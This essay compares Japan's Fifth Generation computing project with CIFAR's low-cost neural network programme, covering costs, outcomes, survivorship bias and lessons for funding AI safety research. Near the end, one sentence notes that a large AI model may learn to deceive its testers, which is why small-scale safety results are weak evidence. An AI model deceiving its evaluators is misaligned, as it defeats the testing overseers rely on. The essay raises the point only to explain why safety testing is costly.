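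Training is a stronger argument. A June 1992 New York Times article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, estimated that the project had trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, in advanced computer science. Hervé Gallaire, who had run a similar European laboratory, saw little actual use of the technology but expected Japanese companies to draw heavily on those skills when they began designing parallel computers (*Report on FGCS Project*). If the project trained 1,000 people, it cost ¥54 million per person, or more than US$400,000. The money also paid for research and machines, but a government that mainly wanted trained engineers could have trained them for much less.

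In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German AI researcher Wolfgang Bibel put the project's economic impact at "probably close to zero" but thought it too early to judge basic research that way. He proposed comparing the world with the project to the world without it. On that basis, he credited the project with training young researchers across Japanese industry and prompting rival programmes abroad, including Britain's Alvey. The second effect is hard to value because those programmes also had mixed results.

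Most of these verdicts came from people sympathetic to the project. Its own director chaired the evaluation workshop in June 1992, and ten foreign researchers who had cooperated with the project gave the main presentations. One of them, Ehud Shapiro (1992), joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had come to pressure two MITI officials into extending ICOT. But he also reported that some speakers called the investment in hardware a mistake. *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri 1997) gives a less favorable assessment by economists, who found that the project had spread knowledge well but doubted that it was a model for others.

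### What Canada paid for

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, a program gives it examples and adjusts those strengths to reduce its mistakes, so nobody writes rules for it.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is a charity that gets money from the Canadian government, two provinces and private donors. Hinton told CIFAR that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because it offered him a fellowship. Canada's national science funder, NSERC, also supported him. But CIFAR's first AI programme ended in the mid-1990s, just as interest in neural networks was falling again, so its support was less steady than it may now appear.

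In 2004, Hinton asked CIFAR to fund a new programme on neural computation. Bengio, who joined the programme, later recalled that the timing could hardly have been worse. Networks with many layers were hard to train, and other methods with tidier mathematics did about as well on the small datasets then available.

The applicants nevertheless had evidence that their approach could work. Hinton had co-written a famous 1986 paper on how to train networks with several layers. Yann LeCun, another early member of the programme, had built networks at Bell Laboratories that were reading more than a tenth of American cheques by the late 1990s. Neural networks were unfashionable, but they already worked commercially on a narrow task. Nobody had yet shown that they would work on much harder ones.

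Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, says the programme aimed to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to use the answers to build computers that learn in similar ways. CIFAR set no deadline for building a machine. Its programmes ran for five years at a time, with a review before each renewal. Members kept their university posts and met regularly to compare results. In 2005 the programme started a week-long summer school for 28 students.

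The programme probably cost less than C$1 million a year, because CIFAR mostly paid for a network of people who already had salaries and laboratories. Even at C$1 million a year, the ten years Hinton led it would have cost C$10 million, about one-fortieth of what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation, before adjusting for inflation.

### How neural networks won

The first important result came within two years, in 2006, when Hinton and two colleagues found a way to train a deep network one layer at a time. Each layer learned to describe the output of the layer below, and a final round of training then adjusted all the layers together. Their network misread 1.25% of a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 1.4% for a leading rival method. The difference of 15 digits in 10,000 was too small to impress a government minister, but the result showed specialists that deep networks could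 be trained. Bengio writes in his CV that American funders and technology companies then took an interest. Hinton's students applied the method to speech recognition, and several companies adopted it.

The result that convinced almost everyone came in 2012, in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained a network on 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. Given five guesses at each new picture, it failed to name the object 15.3% of the time. The runner-up, which used other methods, failed 26.2% of the time.

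CIFAR deserves only part of the credit. The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's team in the United States had assembled with help from thousands of online workers. The Toronto team trained the network on two graphics chips that Nvidia had developed mainly for video games. The network's design owed a lot to the one LeCun had built at Bell Laboratories. A Swiss group outside the CIFAR programme had used similar networks and chips in 2011 to recognise traffic signs more accurately than people could.

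The winning network also didn't use the layer-by-layer training from 2006. That method was no longer necessary with enough labelled data, a fast enough chip and a few improvements to ordinary training. CIFAR's programme had supported the right people and the right general idea, but its first celebrated method was needed only temporarily.

The Swiss result suggests that deep learning would have arrived without CIFAR. The programme may have brought it forward by a few years and probably explains why so many of the field's leaders worked in Canada.

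### Large and planned, or small and open

| | Japan | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 1982–1992 | 2004–2014, under Hinton |
| Cost | About US$417 million | Probably under C$10 million |
| General approach | Logic programming | Neural networks |
| Who did the work | A central institute with staff lent by manufacturers | Researchers at their own universities |
| Target | A prototype of a set size and speed | None for any particular machine |
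| Shown at the start | Prolog and small programs | Networks that read cheques |

Each funder supported one general approach for about ten years, so patience alone can't explain the difference in results.

The two programs differed more in how easily they could change direction. CIFAR's members could drop a training method as soon as a better one appeared, because nobody had built a factory or an institute around it. ICOT could replace Prolog, but its processors, operating system and databases all depended on some form of logic programming. If logic programming had proved to be the wrong approach, the institute would have had little left. The New York Times concluded in 1992 that Japan's ability to stick to a long-term plan, usually a strength, had become a liability.

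Gallaire took the opposite view and advised any new centre to stick to one type of technology, because researchers learn more by studying the same one from several angles. This is sensible advice for a single laboratory, but it would be more convincing as advice to a government if someone else were funding the alternatives and the laboratory did not also have to commit to special hardware.

Ordinary computers improved so quickly that they made ICOT's machines pointless, much as general progress in AI led Britain to cancel part of Safeguarded AI. The same improvement made neural networks work. An official can ask whether a proposed system would benefit from better commercial technology or have to compete with it. The official only has to guess that commercial technology will keep getting better, not forecast which design will win.

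### Do neural networks prove the case?

People often use the history of neural networks to argue for funding unproven research. For example, Siegel (2015), in *How Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton revolutionized artificial intelligence*, wrote that Hinton's story illustrates the importance of funding basic research. The story shows that experts can be wrong to dismiss an idea, and that a reviewer who followed prevailing opinion in 2004 would have missed a very good investment, but it can't show how often such investments succeed.

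The difficulty is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded. Suppose 50 funders each give C$10 million to a different unfashionable idea. Forty-nine achieve little, and one leads to a new industry. Writers discuss that one for decades, and few people can name the others. A reader who knows only the famous case may think that such research usually succeeds, when the true rate is 2%. The C$500 million may still have been well spent, depending on how much the one success was worth.

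One of the forgotten cases is Japan's own funding of neural networks. When the Fifth Generation project ended, MITI started a ten-year successor called Real World Computing. Kahaner (1992) lists neural computing among its four main technologies, along with optical computing, massively parallel computing and logic programming. Treleaven noticed that the plan was almost identical to the old one, with "neural networks" in place of "logic". Supporters of the new project hoped for US$30–40 million a year, dozens of times what CIFAR's programme cost.

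Computerworld's *Japan RWC project offers glimpses into IT future* describes what 54 laboratories exhibited at the end of the programme, including face recognition, a search engine that could find a song from humming, and software that joined PCs into a supercomputer. Only 19% of the research was ready to sell. Some of the work was useful, but none of it started a revolution. Japan had supported neural networks for ten years while they were out of favour, but the programme ended a decade before the data and chips were good enough.

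To test the argument fairly, a researcher could list every programme that a group of funders approved in, say, 1985, 1995 and 2005, including those that ended quietly, note which ones most experts doubted at the time, and follow them all for 20 years. Neural computation was one of 14 programmes that CIFAR was running when Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* appeared, and the other 13 would be a good place to start. But those 14 leave out programmes that CIFAR had already closed, such as its first one on AI.

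The researcher would then have to estimate what each programme changed. For CIFAR, this means comparing the actual history with one in which Hinton had only his NSERC grants and the Swiss group carried on as before. The researcher should also track unfashionable proposals that funders rejected, because some may have succeeded anyway and others may have disappeared for lack of a small grant.

CIFAR might do well in such a test. If each of its 14 programmes had cost C$10 million and 13 had achieved nothing, the total of C$140 million would still be tiny compared with the value of the industry that grew out of the fourteenth. Not everyone would count that industry as a pure benefit. Hinton and Bengio now spend much of their time warning about the technology they helped create, and if CIFAR brought deep learning forward by a few years, it also left less time to make it safe.

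### Would small sums be enough now?

CIFAR could spend so little partly because others paid for the expensive parts. Video game players had financed the development of the chips, and ImageNet was free for researchers to use. The two chips in Toronto sold for a few hundred dollars each. Training took less than a week, and even six days at full speed on both chips would have amounted to only about 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations. Training a frontier model now takes at least ten million times as many.

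Some AI safety research still costs little. The Alignment Project's grant holders found a weakness in a popular training method without building a frontier model, and mathematicians mostly need salaries. The Canadian example is still useful for this work. A government can support several groups with different ideas for five years at a time, fund their meetings and the training of students, and let them change their methods.

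The example is less helpful when a safety design has to control a very capable AI. In 2006, a small network that read digits slightly better than its rivals was evidence for deep learning, because larger networks turned out to have the same strengths. A small model that behaves well is weaker evidence about a large one, because the large one may have learned to deceive its testers. Testing the design will eventually require a large experiment, which will cost more than a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

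Even then, a funder can copy the order in which neural networks developed. Researchers tested them on digits, then speech, then a million photographs, and companies began spending very large sums only after each test had succeeded. Japan committed to building a large machine before anyone had shown that logic programs needed one.

If a government has to pay for large computers, it can reduce the risk by renting time on ordinary AI chips or buying chips that other researchers can use later. This would suit LawZero, Bengio's current project, which plans to have its own computers. ICOT's software eventually ran on ordinary machines, but only after a further two-year project to rewrite it.
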